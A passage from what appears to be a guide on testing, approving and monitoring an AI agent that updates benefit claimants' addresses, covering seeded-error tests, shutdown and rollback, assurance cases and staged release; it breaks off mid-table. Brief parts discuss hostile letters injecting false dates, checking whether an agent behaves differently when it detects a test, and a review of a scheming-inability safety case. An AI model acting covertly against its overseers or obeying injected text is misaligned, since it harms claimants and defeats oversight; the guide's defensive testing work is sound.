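Public bodies may struggle to provide enough time and skilled staff. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials from three federal agencies, two state agencies and one municipal agency about the oversight of existing digital projects. They used the answers to judge how well the same oversight structures would work for agents.

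Officials in project teams usually contacted the data protection, security or accessibility unit when something changed, such as when a project started using a new kind of data. These units could veto a project but generally were not involved after approving it. Some officials had reduced the scope of a project before showing it to the units. Only one of the six reported an AI-specific governance body with formal authority. Staff outside digital teams often had heavy workloads and few digital skills, so they saw overseeing a faulty tool as another burden.

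Schmitz and colleagues conclude that agents would make these existing problems worse. An agent can produce far more events than a separate approval unit can discuss with the department using it, so they recommend moving much of the oversight to operational staff, with some central coordination. They also want non-technical staff to help design the screens for supervising agents. For the benefits agency, this would mean involving caseworkers before anyone builds the approval screen.

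The study's evidence is thin. The researchers recruited all six officials through an AI course that one researcher coordinated, and they acknowledge that the results don't transfer directly to other countries. The interviews also did not measure how well anyone reviewed an agent's work. They do suggest that an assurer should ask who will have time for oversight after launch, because an approval document may name a team without that time.

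### A seeded-error test

In a seeded-error test, testers put proposals they know to be wrong into the normal review queue and count how many the caseworkers refuse.

Mistakes the agent made in earlier tests are the best errors to use, because they are as plausible as the ones caseworkers will face. Invented errors, such as a move dated 2062, are often too easy to spot. The test should include wrong dates, changes to a partner's record and post redirected to the wrong relative. It should also include some correct proposals that look unusual, to show whether reviewers refuse anything odd.

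The agency can run the test in its closed environment before launch and repeat it later in the live queue. There, the record system has to discard any seeded proposal that a caseworker approves, and testers should confirm that it does before they add the first one. Staff should know that the agency runs such tests, but not which proposals are seeded.

The seeded errors also need to be rare, because caseworkers would probably become more suspicious than in normal work if, for example, one proposal in five were wrong. If the agency handles 200,000 changes over about 250 working days, caseworkers see 800 proposals a day. At an error rate of 2 per cent, 16 of those are already wrong. Adding five seeded errors a day raises the rate only to about 2.6 per cent and gives the testers 100 results in four weeks.

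The ICO suggests a related exercise that it calls "mystery shopping", in which a reviewer who disagrees with the AI receives deliberately misleading information. In the benefits agency, testers might respond to a caseworker's refusal by showing her a confidently worded but false explanation of the proposed date, then record whether she changes her mind.

#### From catch rate to wrong addresses

Suppose that 2 per cent of the agent's proposed changes are wrong and that caseworkers catch 70 per cent of those. In a year, the agent would propose 4,000 wrong changes, and 1,200 of them would reach claimants' records. That is 0.6 per cent of all changes, six times the limit of one in a thousand. To meet the limit, caseworkers would have to catch 95 per cent of the errors, or the agent's error rate would have to fall to about 0.33 per cent.

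If caseworkers catch 70 of 100 seeded errors, the 95 per cent interval for their catch rate is about 60 to 78 per cent, so about 880 to 1,580 wrong changes could get through each year. Seven caseworkers would see only about 14 seeded errors each, too few to compare individuals fairly.

Caseworkers stop fewer errors if they see only some of the proposals. Suppose the agency sends them a tenth of all changes, and that tenth contains half the errors. A catch rate of 70 per cent would then stop only 35 per cent of all errors, and 2,600 wrong changes a year would get through. Yorke makes the same point that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. She did not test reviewers, but in her experiment the share of outputs flagged for review ranged from 0.9 to 41.0 per cent.

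Forecasts of the benefits of AI sometimes assume the share of errors that staff will catch, without measuring it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a system that flags possible errors in US food assistance payments for staff to check. It assumes that staff correct 80 per cent of the real errors they review. This is reasonable in a simulation, but an agency could not rely on the same figure in its assurance case, which needs to show how many errors its staff actually correct.

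#### Workload

In the same simulation, extra staff time lets reviewers check more flags, but the chance of correcting each error stays at 80 per cent. Real reviewers may become less accurate when they hurry. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) summarises Green's comments about overseers with many cases and a tight schedule.

Seven caseworkers who each spend six hours a day on reviews have just over three minutes for each of the 800 proposals. If the queue doubles after a rent increase, they have about a minute and a half, which may not be enough to read the letter. If their catch rate then fell from 70 to 50 per cent, the share of all proposals that are wrong and still get through would rise from 0.6 to 1 per cent, even though the agent had not changed.

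The agency should run the seeded-error test with both a normal queue and a long one. It can then set a maximum number of reviews per caseworker and hold further cases once the queue reaches that number. Holding cases delays changes, which is inconvenient, but approving changes unread would remove the protection the agency promised.

### Override, shutdown and undo measures

The British testing framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, adds three measures to operational acceptance. The override rate is the percentage of AI decisions that human operators override. Mean time to shutdown is the average time from starting a shutdown to fully disabling the system. The undo request rate is the percentage of AI decisions that are later reversed. All three are worth collecting, but a service that is working badly can still score well on each of them.

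#### Override rate

Boban notes that a high override rate may indicate a lack of trust or a poorly performing model. A low rate is just as hard to interpret. If caseworkers never refuse a correct proposal, the override rate is the agent's error rate multiplied by their catch rate, so very different services can have the same figure:

| Agent's error rate | Reviewers' catch rate | Override rate | Wrong changes getting through each year |
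|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 100% | 1.4% | 0 |
| 2% | 70% | 1.4% | 1,200 |
| 14% | 10% | 1.4% | 25,200 |

The seeded-error test distinguishes these services because it measures the catch rate directly.

A benefits agency should not set a target for reducing overrides, since caseworkers could meet it by approving more mistakes. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted social science, took a better approach by counting it as a successfully contained failure when the human researcher refused to approve flawed work. The agency could likewise record a justified refusal as an error by the agent and a success for the reviewer.

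#### Mean time to shutdown

The agency should report the longest shutdown time as well as the average, because one very slow shutdown may not be apparent from the average. If nine rehearsals take ten seconds each and the tenth takes half an hour, the average is just over three minutes. The agency should also hold some rehearsals at night or when the usual operator is away.

Shutdown time leaves out the time before anyone decides to stop the agent. At 100 cases an hour, a fault that staff notice after four hours affects up to 400 cases. Cutting the shutdown from 60 seconds to 30 would reduce that by less than one case. Detection was also the larger delay in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests. Testers should therefore introduce a fault without warning the operators and measure the time from the first wrong action to the last.

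#### Undo request rate

Claimants can ask for a correction only if they know about the mistake. When the agent records the wrong postal address, the letter telling the claimant about the change may go to that address. Someone who is overpaid may not report it. A low undo rate can therefore mean that errors are hidden, particularly the ones that harm claimants most.

A high rate may be harmless, because some people move twice in a month or change their minds about where they want their post. The agency should record why staff reversed each change, and count requests separately from completed reversals, because a claimant may ask for a correction and not get one. It can also phone a random sample of claimants on the number already on file to ask whether their new details are right.

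### Stopping the agent halfway

The stop control should work in conventional software, by withdrawing the agent's credentials and ending its run, because a message telling the model to stop is only another instruction. Testers then use it at different points in a change of address:

| When testers stop the agent | What they should find | What a caseworker does next |
|---|---|---|
| After it reads the letter | No change to the record | Handles the case from the beginning |
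| While the record system is saving the address | Either the complete old address or the complete new one | Checks which, then completes or reverses the change |
| After the save but before the recalculation | The new address with the old payment | Runs the recalculation or restores the old address |
| After the recalculation but before the letter | A new payment that the claimant doesn't know about | Checks the change and writes to the claimant |

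Every interrupted case should appear on a list for staff. If testers stop the agent with 20 cases open, they should find all 20 on the list. As in the other tests, they should wait for the overnight jobs to finish before checking the results.

#### Restoring the record

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend being able to roll an agent back to a version that behaved well. Rolling back prevents further mistakes but does not repair the records the faulty version changed.

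The record system should keep the old value with each change, so that staff can reverse changes one at a time. Restoring the whole database from last night's backup would usually cause new harm, because it would erase every correct change that other people had made since then. Testers can make the agent save a wrong address, have a caseworker update the claimant's phone number, and then reverse the address change. The new phone number should remain. In another test, the claimant reports a second move before the reversal, and the system should warn staff that they are about to overwrite a newer address.

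Testers also need to try this on a large batch. Suppose a fault affects 400 cases and each takes 15 minutes to check and repair. That is 100 hours of work, or more than two days for all seven caseworkers, who could do no other reviews in that time.

#### Correcting the payment

Correcting an address or date does not by itself repay money. Suppose a claimant moved home on 3 March and her support should have risen by £20 a week from that date, but the agent recorded the move as 31 March. She is owed £80 for the four weeks in between. After a caseworker corrects the date, the rules engine should calculate the arrears from 3 March, and the payment system should pay them once, even if the caseworker submits the correction twice.

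Testers should also try the opposite error, in which the claimant receives £80 too much. A caseworker should review the case before the system starts taking the money back, because the mistake was the agency's and a sudden deduction could leave her short of rent. Testers should also check that the correction reaches other systems, since the housing office may still hold the wrong date after the benefits record is fixed.

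### Serving claimants without the agent

People keep moving house while the agent is switched off. If a caseworker takes ten minutes to process a change by hand, the seven caseworkers can complete about 250 a day. The other 550 or so each day would join a backlog, which would reach about 2,750 after a working week.

The older web form is a much better fallback. If it can handle 85 per cent of moves, as in the earlier example, only 120 cases a day need a caseworker. These would take 20 hours, which is well within the team's capacity. The agency therefore has good reason to maintain the form after the agent launches. It should also keep a telephone route open for people who can't use the form.

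The fallback test should be unannounced and involve real staff. Testers switch off the agent in the test environment and send through a normal day's cases. They check that claimants see the fallback route, that nobody has to submit their letter twice and that urgent cases reach a caseworker first. In its guidance, the ICO suggests agreeing how long an alternative can be used while developers repair the AI system. The benefits agency can base that period on the backlog it measures in the test.

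Caseworkers may become slower or less accurate as the agent takes over more of the work. Boban asks organisations to assess this loss of skill where staff validate AI outputs or would have to take over after a failure. The agency could switch the agent off for one afternoon every three months, have caseworkers process the cases by hand, and compare their speed and accuracy with earlier results. If both decline, the caseworkers need more practice and may be catching fewer of the agent's mistakes.

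## Deciding whether the evidence supports release

By now the benefits agency may have a reliability report, a penetration test, a red-team report and the results of a seeded-error test, all written by different people. None of these is enough on its own for the approving official to decide whether to let the agent change claimants' records. Reading them together can also mislead her. If one team tested last month's version of the agent and another tested this month's, both reports may be accurate even though no version has passed both tests.

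### From separate results to an assurance case

An assurance case is a written argument that a system is good enough for a defined use. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, divide it into claims, evidence and an argument that connects them. The argument has to give reasons why test results support a claim about live service. After reviewing 240 documented testing practices, they concluded that this argument is the weakest part of the case for agents, because a team can meet every process requirement and still have little reason to expect the same behaviour in service. The problem is probably milder in a benefits office than in a military headquarters, where an enemy is trying to deceive the system, but their advice suits both. They found no support for broad claims about a whole system, but narrower claims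 can be supported if the test methods are mature enough.

"The address-change agent is safe" is too broad. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and similar machines, recommends that the main claim name the system and model versions, the tasks, the tools, the authority structure and the criteria for acceptable risk. The agency might claim that version 12 of its agent, with its present model, instructions and tools, can save ordinary changes of address without approval and get no more than one in a thousand wrong. It would then need supporting claims like these:

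| Supporting claim | Evidence | Why the evidence supports it | What would make it fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent meets the error limit | 10,000 test cases | The cases are a random sample of last year's work, and two caseworkers agreed on each answer | A new model, or a new kind of letter from landlords |
| A hostile letter can't change another claimant's record | Penetration test using the agent's credentials | The record system refuses the request, whatever the model's output | A new tool or wider permissions |
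| Live behaviour will resemble test behaviour | Matched cases with and without signs of a test | Error rates were similar in both halves | More mistakes in the first supervised live cases |

The last column matters more for agents than for most software. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that traditional assurance cases assume a fairly stable system and body of evidence, with people managing each change. It recommends that an agent's assurance case also track the authority people have delegated to the agent, changed assumptions, remaining unknowns and events that invalidate the argument.

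A completed checklist contains much less, since "Accuracy test: done" could describe the agent above or one that somebody tried on 30 easy letters. Checklists do help a team notice a missing test, and in the British draft operating model, the Central Digital and Data Office tries to improve on them by scoring the answers. It gives one point for "We have tested this" and four for an answer that includes evidence, a control, its owner and what the team learned. However, its template for tracking evidence has columns for the claim, the location of the evidence, the owner and the status, but none for the argument, so a team could fill in every row without explaining why results from last year's letters should apply to next year's.

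Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, suggest asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. Suppose the agency believes that its agent fails in 0.02 per cent of cases, and a critic thinks the rate is 0.5 per cent. The chance of seeing 100 clean cases in a row is 98 per cent if the agency is right and 61 per cent if the critic is right, so this result hardly helps to decide between them. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby describe subtracts the second probability from the first and divides by their sum. It gives 0.24 for 100 clean cases and almost 1, the maximum, for 3,000. They usually prefer rough judgements such as "low" or "high" to these numbers. This is sensible, because nobody can reliably estimate such probabilities for a red team's failure to break in.

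An Australian example shows how a safety case can claim more than its evidence supports. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a case for a government pilot in which GPT-4o replaced one of two human reviewers of suppliers' tenders. The case claims that the new process was at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. In 200 synthetic tenders, human pairs were inconsistent 3.0 per cent of the time and human-AI pairs 2.8 per cent, against a limit of 5 per cent. If those percentages count tenders, the difference is less than half a tender. Consistency also does not show that either reviewer was right, and the case gives no comparable figures for fairness or safety.

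### Assurance cases as advocacy

The people who write an assurance case usually want the system to go live, so they may collect only evidence in its favour. This has happened even in aviation, which has far more experience of such cases. After the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006, an independent review found that writing its safety case had become "essentially a paperwork and 'tick-box' exercise", as *Ethical Assurance* (2021) recounts. A bad assurance case may be more dangerous than a bad checklist, because an official who would have questioned a bare list may trust a fluent argument.

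Bloomfield and Rushby's main safeguard is a systematic search for defeaters, which are reasons why the argument may be wrong. A defeater can weaken the evidence, as when the team discovers that testers used an earlier version of the agent, or contradict the claim, as when a pile of post is returned. The team resolves each defeater or records a decision to accept it. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends also recording the reasons for dismissing a defeater, so that a reviewer can check them. The agency could also ask someone to write a countercase, which uses the same evidence to argue that the agent will send letters to the wrong houses.

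Outside reviewers are another safeguard. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's published argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on the review. They found that the case did not define severe harm or make clear whether the system included the tools around the model. They judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on the test tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the same abilities in deployment. An agency would have the same problem if it tested an agent on tidy letters and then made a claim about all letters.

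This is good evidence that outsiders can find gaps, but not that finding them prevents accidents. The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, which offsets the developer's bias but may introduce the opposite one. Bloomfield had also helped to devise the review method being tested. *Ethical Assurance* notes that statistically meaningful data on the effect of safety cases is hard to obtain. Auditors may also disagree about the same case. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) cites research that found no plausible justification for using numerical confidence scores to decide which critical systems to deploy. The approving official will learn more from a list of unresolved doubts than from a numerical score.

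### Who sets the limits and who tests

Yorke's analysis of official documents shows how governments currently divide this work. She selected 37 documents that she treated as current in October 2026, drawing on an existing collection on British AI governance and searches of official websites. UK-level bodies issued 19 and EU bodies 18. Each document concerned AI used by officials or in public services, and set expectations about records, disclosure or checking outputs. Yorke excluded drafts, consultation versions and blogs. She used AI tools to help sort the passages and checked every entry herself, but she reports no rate of agreement with a second coder.

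The UK documents mostly require each public body to check its own use of AI, and they seldom specify what happens if a system fails a check. The EU AI Act places substantial testing duties on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under their own name. Providers must state accuracy levels in the instructions for use, whereas the UK transparency template lets a body omit the model's specification for some off-the-shelf products. Under both approaches, the organisation responsible for the test also largely decides which measures and pass marks to use.

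The contrast may be smaller in practice, because a public authority that builds an agent on a bought-in model can itself be the provider. The comparison also sets an EU statute beside British guidance and leaves out the national guidance of EU member states. Yorke studied what the documents require, so her findings do not show whether anyone complies.

Yorke doesn't regard this discretion as a failure in itself. There is a good reason for it, since a benefits agency knows better than a legislature how a wrong address can harm a claimant. The danger is that one team chooses the limit, runs the test and gains from a pass. The agency can avoid this by giving those jobs to different people.

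The senior official who answers for the service should set the limits, after hearing from caseworkers, lawyers and groups that represent claimants. Neither the developers nor the supplier should set them. Central government can usefully set a minimum, but it may be too lax for a particular service. For example, at the tier for benefits triage, the British draft allows accuracy to differ by up to five percentage points between protected groups. If accuracy were five points lower for the 4,000 people who write to the agency in Welsh, that would mean 200 extra mistakes a year.

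Developers should run the everyday tests, since they know where the agent is fragile and can fix it quickly. The tests that decide release need testers who did not build the agent and whose manager has no launch date to meet. They should keep the final cases and answers to themselves, because developers who have seen these may adjust the agent to fit, even unintentionally.

The separation should go further when the possible harm is greater. The British draft requires external audit only at its highest tier. For the address-change agent, another team in the agency could run the reliability tests, while outsiders do the red teaming and review the assurance case. An outside firm may still hope for the next contract, so it would be better for another department to appoint it. Reviewers also need enough information. Barrett and colleagues had little contact with DeepMind and spent some of their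 time reconstructing risk analyses the company had not published.

### What public law adds

Testers compare a system with its requirements, but a requirement may itself be unlawful. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used annual income figures from the tax office to look for overpaid benefits. If a person did not supply details of her earnings, the system could spread her annual income evenly across 26 fortnights and calculate a debt. But the law based her benefit on what she had earned in each fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when she had no work and was entitled to full support.

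The software did this calculation as designed, so a unit test based on the written rule would have passed. A comparison with real payslips might have exposed the wrong amounts, but the calculation also lacked legal authority, which no test could have supplied. In 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated this way was not valid. The Royal Commission into the scheme reported in 2023 that government lawyers had raised doubts about the method before it began, and called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

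The address-change agent therefore needs a legal review as well as tests. The UK Government's AI playbook advises teams to seek legal advice early, and the lawyers' first task is to find the agency's authority to automate the decision. In Britain, the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make many benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. The Act long predates language models, so the agency should get written advice on whether it covers a date that a model has chosen.

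A claimant also needs reasons she can check. "We used 3 March because your message gave that date" lets her spot a mistake, but "our system processed your change" does not. The service should build this explanation from the recorded message, letter and date, not from the model's own account.

Under the Equality Act 2010, public bodies must consider how their work affects people with protected characteristics, such as disabled people. The agency should include its separate results for claimant groups in the assurance case, because a good average error rate doesn't meet that duty. It also needs to keep the versions, documents, tool calls and approvals behind each decision for at least as long as someone can challenge that decision. Central government departments must publish a transparency record for algorithmic tools they use in decisions, but that record describes the tool, so it won't help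 a tribunal reconstruct one claimant's case.

Someone who disputes a benefit decision can normally ask the department to reconsider it and then appeal to a tribunal. Testers can check whether this works for the agent's decisions by challenging a wrong date. They see whether the challenge reaches a caseworker who has the original letter, can change the decision and does not simply run the agent again.

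### What to require from suppliers

Much of the evidence is in the hands of the company that supplies the model. The UK Government's playbook suggests writing supplier transparency into contracts. The Government Digital Service planned to update the playbook's section on buying AI in April 2026, so a buyer should look for the latest version. For an agent that changes records, the contract should cover at least the following:

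| Requirement | What to ask for | If the supplier refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, and a period during which it will stay available | Use a model that the agency or its host can keep fixed |
| Test results | The method, number of cases and failures behind each score | Give the supplier's score no weight and test more |
| Access for independent testing | Written permission for outside testers to send cases and attacks | Do not release the agent |
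| Incident notice | Notice within a day of a breach or serious fault, including one found by another customer | Keep sensitive data out of the product, or buy another |
| Notice of changes | Notice, with time to retest, before changes to the model, its filters or hosted tools | Do not let the agent change records without approval |

Suppliers sometimes have good reason to withhold evidence, since details of a successful attack can help other attackers. Barrett and colleagues recommend that the developer disclose that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers under controlled access. If the supplier still refuses, the missing evidence remains an open doubt in the assurance case, and the agency has to find other evidence, reduce the agent's authority or choose another product. A small council has little bargaining power alone and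 may do better by buying jointly.

Commercial secrecy does not relieve the agency of its legal duties. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty because it had not taken reasonable steps to check facial recognition software for racial or sex bias. The manufacturer had kept details of the training data confidential, and the court did not accept this as an excuse.

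### A release decision for the address-change agent

Suppose the senior official fixed the limits below before testing, along with the consequence of missing each one. The results are invented.

| Subject | Limit | Result | If missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary moves | At most 4 wrong in 10,000 cases | 2 wrong | Refuse release |
| Post sent somewhere other than home | None wrong in 3,000 cases | 41 wrong | Caseworkers handle these cases |
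| Messages in Welsh | None wrong in 3,000 cases | None wrong, but only 600 cases available | Caseworkers handle these cases |
| Review of payment reductions | Caseworkers catch at least 95 of 100 seeded errors | 78 caught | Caseworkers process reductions without the agent |
| Other claimants' records | The record system refuses every attempt made with the agent's credentials | All refused | Refuse release |
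| Hostile letters | No disclosure of anyone's address in 300 attempts at each goal | No disclosure, but one false date accepted | Refuse release |
| Stopping the agent | Every interrupted case appears on the staff list | All 20 listed | Refuse release |
| Law | Written advice confirms the agency's authority, and the appeal route works | Both in place | Refuse release |
| Supplier | Notice before any change of model | 30 days agreed | Refuse release |

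These results support releasing the agent with narrower authority. The agent may save ordinary moves, while caseworkers handle redirected post, messages in Welsh and changes that reduce a payment. If those groups contain 2,000, 4,000 and 20,000 cases a year and do not overlap, the agent handles 174,000 cases a year and caseworkers handle 26,000, or 104 each working day. At ten minutes each, these take about 17 of the 42 hours that the seven caseworkers have for such work each day. People who write in Welsh should not have to wait longer, so the approval sets the same deadline for their cases as for everyone else's.

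The official set a separate limit for redirected post because the agency can't recall a letter, and she should not drop it after seeing the result. A manager might argue that the agent is accurate enough overall for full release. Redirected post makes up only 1 per cent of cases, so even with its errors there, the agent would get about 0.03 per cent of ordinary and redirected moves wrong, well below one in a thousand. But nearly half of those mistakes, about 27 a year, would send private letters to the wrong house.

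Full release would have required the agent to meet every limit in the table. One successful attempt to open another claimant's record would have meant refusal, even if the agent had made no mistakes in the 10,000 ordinary cases.

The lead tester signs to confirm that the results are accurate, the lawyer signs the legal advice, and the outside reviewer signs an opinion that lists unresolved doubts, but none of them accepts the risk on the agency's behalf. The British draft is unclear about who does. It makes the senior responsible owner accountable for the decision to go live and requires her to consult the departmental assurance board, but elsewhere it says the board approves that decision. The agency should name one person to accept the risk. Here that is the senior responsible owner, who has the authority to refuse release and will be accountable for the harm if she approves it.

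Her statement should express the remaining risk in terms of claimants. The best estimate is 35 wrong addresses a year among the 174,000 cases, with a 95 per cent upper bound of about 110. She also accepts that a hostile letter may occasionally get a false date into a record, that attackers may try something the red team did not, and that the agent may behave differently outside the tests. Richard and colleagues recommend making someone responsible for such uncertainty and setting conditions under which the approval expires. This one expires after six months, or earlier if anyone changes the model, instructions or tools. It covers only ordinary moves, so a manager who later wants the agent to redirect post will need 3,000 clean cases of that kind and a new signature.

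## Releasing in stages, monitoring and testing again after changes

The address-change agent's approval covers 174,000 ordinary moves a year, or about 700 each working day. The agency should start the agent on a few of these cases, check them closely and add more as evidence from live work builds up. The approval was based on results from a test environment, and the agent may handle real claimants differently.

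The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend increasing an agent's access and independence in phases, and using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or withdraw them. Singapore's framework for agents, as reproduced by compliancehub.wiki (2026), also recommends a gradual rollout, because nobody can anticipate every risk. An agency still has to choose the size and length of each stage.

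### From proposals to actions

The benefits agency might plan four stages:

| Stage | What the agent does | Ordinary moves it handles | What staff check | Condition for moving up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proposes a change, which a caseworker makes | 100 a day for 30 working days | Every case | At most 2 wrong |
| 2 | Saves the change itself | 70 a day for 45 working days | Every case, before the letter goes out | At most 2 wrong |
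| 3 | Saves the change itself | 350 a day for 50 working days | A random 60 a day | At most 2 wrong among those checked |
| 4 | Saves the change itself | All 700 a day | A random 60 a day | None |

In the first stage, caseworkers should work out the new address and date before they see the agent's proposal, or they may agree with it too readily. At ten minutes a case, this takes about 17 hours a day. They already spend about that long on cases the agent isn't approved to handle, so the total is 34 of their combined 42 hours. The remaining moves go through the web form.

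Staff check about 3,000 cases in each of the first three stages. An agent that gets 0.02 per cent of cases wrong, as it did in the tests, has about a 98 per cent chance of passing a stage. One that gets 0.3 per cent wrong has less than a 1 per cent chance. The agency would therefore notice an agent that did much worse in live service than in testing. But an agent that gets 0.1 per cent wrong would still have about a 40 per cent chance of passing a stage, so these checks can't replace the larger test before release.

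Conventional code should choose the agent's cases at random, so that staff don't pick mostly tidy letters. Random selection also lets the agency compare returned post and complaints between the agent's cases and the others.

The first three stages take 125 working days, or about six months, which is when the approval expires. The official therefore has to sign again before stage 4, this time with evidence from real cases.

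#### Moving back

Moving back should require much less evidence than moving up. The agency might set these rules before the first stage:

- Stop the agent if it discloses an address to someone with no right to it, or changes a record in a way that the log can't explain.
- Return to stage 1 after a third error in any stage, an unexpected change of model version or notice of a serious fault from the supplier.
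- Stay at the current stage, and add no cases, if staff fall behind with their checks or the agent starts referring twice as many cases as usual.

The person on duty should be able to move the agent back a stage without asking anyone, but only the senior responsible owner should be able to move it up. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also suggest automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Here, the record system can do that by refusing the agent's requests to save.

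#### Phased release of conventional software

Engineers have long released conventional software in stages. In a canary release, they give a new version to a small share of users, watch for crashes and slow responses, and then either extend it to more users or withdraw it. CrowdStrike, a security company, skipped this step in July 2024 when it sent a faulty update to its customers all at once, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed.

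Releasing an agent differs from releasing conventional software mainly because an agent's mistakes are harder to see. A crash triggers an alert within seconds, but a letter sent to the wrong house looks like a completed case until somebody reads the file. A canary release of conventional software may need only a few hours, while the agency needs weeks to check enough of an agent's cases. A conventional release usually gives the same software to more people, but an agent's release may also widen its authority. The agency should change either the number of people or the agent's authority at each stage, but not both, as it does between stages 1 and 2, so that it can tell which change caused a problem.

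### Changes that make earlier evidence out of date

Once the agent is live, a change to any of six things can undermine the results that supported its approval:

| What changes | Example | Evidence that may no longer hold |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier replaces the version that reads letters | Error rates, results for claimant groups and red-team results |
| Instructions | A new line asks the agent to close cases sooner | Error rates and the share of cases it refers |
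| Tools | The address directory lists matching flats in a new order | Tests of complete tasks |
| Data | A large landlord redesigns its standard letter | Error rates for that landlord's tenants |
| Permissions | The agent may now update linked claims | The threat model and penetration test |
| Population served | Claimants from another benefit start using the service | The overall error rate and results for claimant groups |

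The last change is easy to miss because it can happen without anyone changing the software. The agency can look for it by tracking the mix of cases, such as the share of letters from hostels. The British testing framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, suggests measuring the statistical distance between recent inputs and earlier data, with an alert when that distance exceeds a set threshold.

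Small changes can also add up. The Responsible AI Institute's *Agentic AI Readiness Checklist for Enterprise Teams* warns that frequent, incremental updates make it hard to tell when a system has changed enough to need a new review. Ten harmless-looking edits to the instructions might together produce an agent that nobody has tested properly. At each renewal, the agency should compare the current version with the last fully tested one, rather than with the previous version.

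### Pinned versions, aliases and forced retirement

A supplier may offer the same model under two kinds of name. A pinned name, which usually contains a date or number, refers to one fixed version. An alias refers to whichever version the supplier currently recommends, so the supplier can switch it to a new model without any change to the agency's code. An agent that changes records should use a pinned name. The agency should also log the version the supplier reports with each response.

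Pinning a model's name keeps the model the same, but the software and computers that run it may still change. In August and September 2025, technical faults at Anthropic lowered the quality of some Claude responses, although the company had not replaced the models. In the worst hour, one fault affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. *Agentic AI Governance Lessons from Financial Services*, also by the Responsible AI Institute, advises organisations to assume that any external dependency can change without notice. The benefits agency could run the same few hundred test cases every morning and investigate any sudden change from the usual pattern of answers.

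Pinning also only delays a change, because suppliers eventually retire old models. Anthropic's policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, which is about 42 working days. If full revalidation takes 20 working days and the first stage of release takes another 30, 60 days' notice is too short. The agency should start testing a replacement before the notice arrives, and send cases to the web form if the replacement is not ready before the old model is retired.

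An agency that runs an open-weight model on computers it controls can keep the model's files, so no supplier can force it to retire the model. It then has to secure and maintain those computers itself, and a model that nobody replaces may become easier to attack as attackers' methods improve.

### Significant changes under US authorisation rules

US federal agencies have to keep monitoring a system's controls after an official authorises the system. NIST's Special Publication 800-37 describes ongoing authorisation, in which the official keeps reviewing current evidence about risk instead of waiting for a fixed renewal date, traditionally every three years. The official reviews the system on a schedule and after any significant change, defined as one likely to substantively affect the system's security or privacy. NIST's examples include upgrading an application or processing personal information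 in a new way, if the change is likely to have that effect.

The definition does not specifically mention a supplier's model update, so the official has to decide whether it counts. For the address-change agent, she should normally treat a new model as a significant change, because the model determines which tool calls the agent makes with claimants' data and the new version may be less resistant to hostile letters. An update to a model that only suggests meeting titles would probably not count.

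Agencies are supposed to analyse a change's security impact before making it, which they can't do if they don't know about it. Under FedRAMP's 2025 rules on change notices, an agency may learn of some changes to a cloud product only afterwards, because the provider has to report "adaptive" changes within ten business days after finishing them. Adding a model to an already approved AI service counts as adaptive, provided that customers' data does not go to new services. An agency that wants advance notice therefore needs it in the contract, and a pinned version protects it better than a notice.

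A security review can pass a new model that is no easier to attack than the old one but misreads more dates. Memorandum M-25-21 partly closes this gap by requiring agencies to monitor high-impact AI for changes in the system, its data and how people use it.

### Comparing two versions

Suppose the current version of the agent succeeds on 95 per cent of a set of awkward cases, and the supplier claims that a new version succeeds on 97 per cent. The agency wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap that size if it exists, known as 80 per cent power. It also accepts a 5 per cent chance of declaring a difference in either direction when there is none. If each version gets its own random sample of cases, the number needed per version is about

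(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.97 × 0.03) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 1,500.

The two numbers in the first bracket are the normal distribution values for a 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power. The second bracket measures how much individual results vary, and 0.02 is the gap. The agency would need 3,000 cases in all, each with an agreed right answer.

Running both versions on the same cases can reduce this number. Some letters are hard for any model, so the two versions often fail on the same ones. Only the cases where one version succeeds and the other fails help to show which version is better.

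Suppose both versions are tested on the same 600 cases. The old version fails 30 and the new one fails 18, including 15 that both fail. That leaves 15 cases that only the old version fails and 3 that only the new one fails. If the versions were equally good, these 18 cases would split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1 per cent of the time. If each version were tested on a different set of 600 cases, the same failure counts would not show a statistically significant difference.

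With that much overlap, about 590 shared cases give 80 per cent power. If the new version failed only where the old one also failed, about 390 would be enough. But if failures occurred at random, regardless of the letter, the agency would still need about 1,500 cases. Pairing would then save it from having to agree the right answers for another 1,500 cases, but would not reduce the number of runs.

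This kind of comparison helps in choosing between versions, but it is a poor way to approve one, because finding no significant difference may only mean that the test was too small. The agency should instead test the new version directly against the limit, as it did before the first release.

### A quick check and a full revalidation

The agency can't repeat all its testing after every small update, so it needs two levels:

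| | Quick check | Full revalidation |
|---|---|---|
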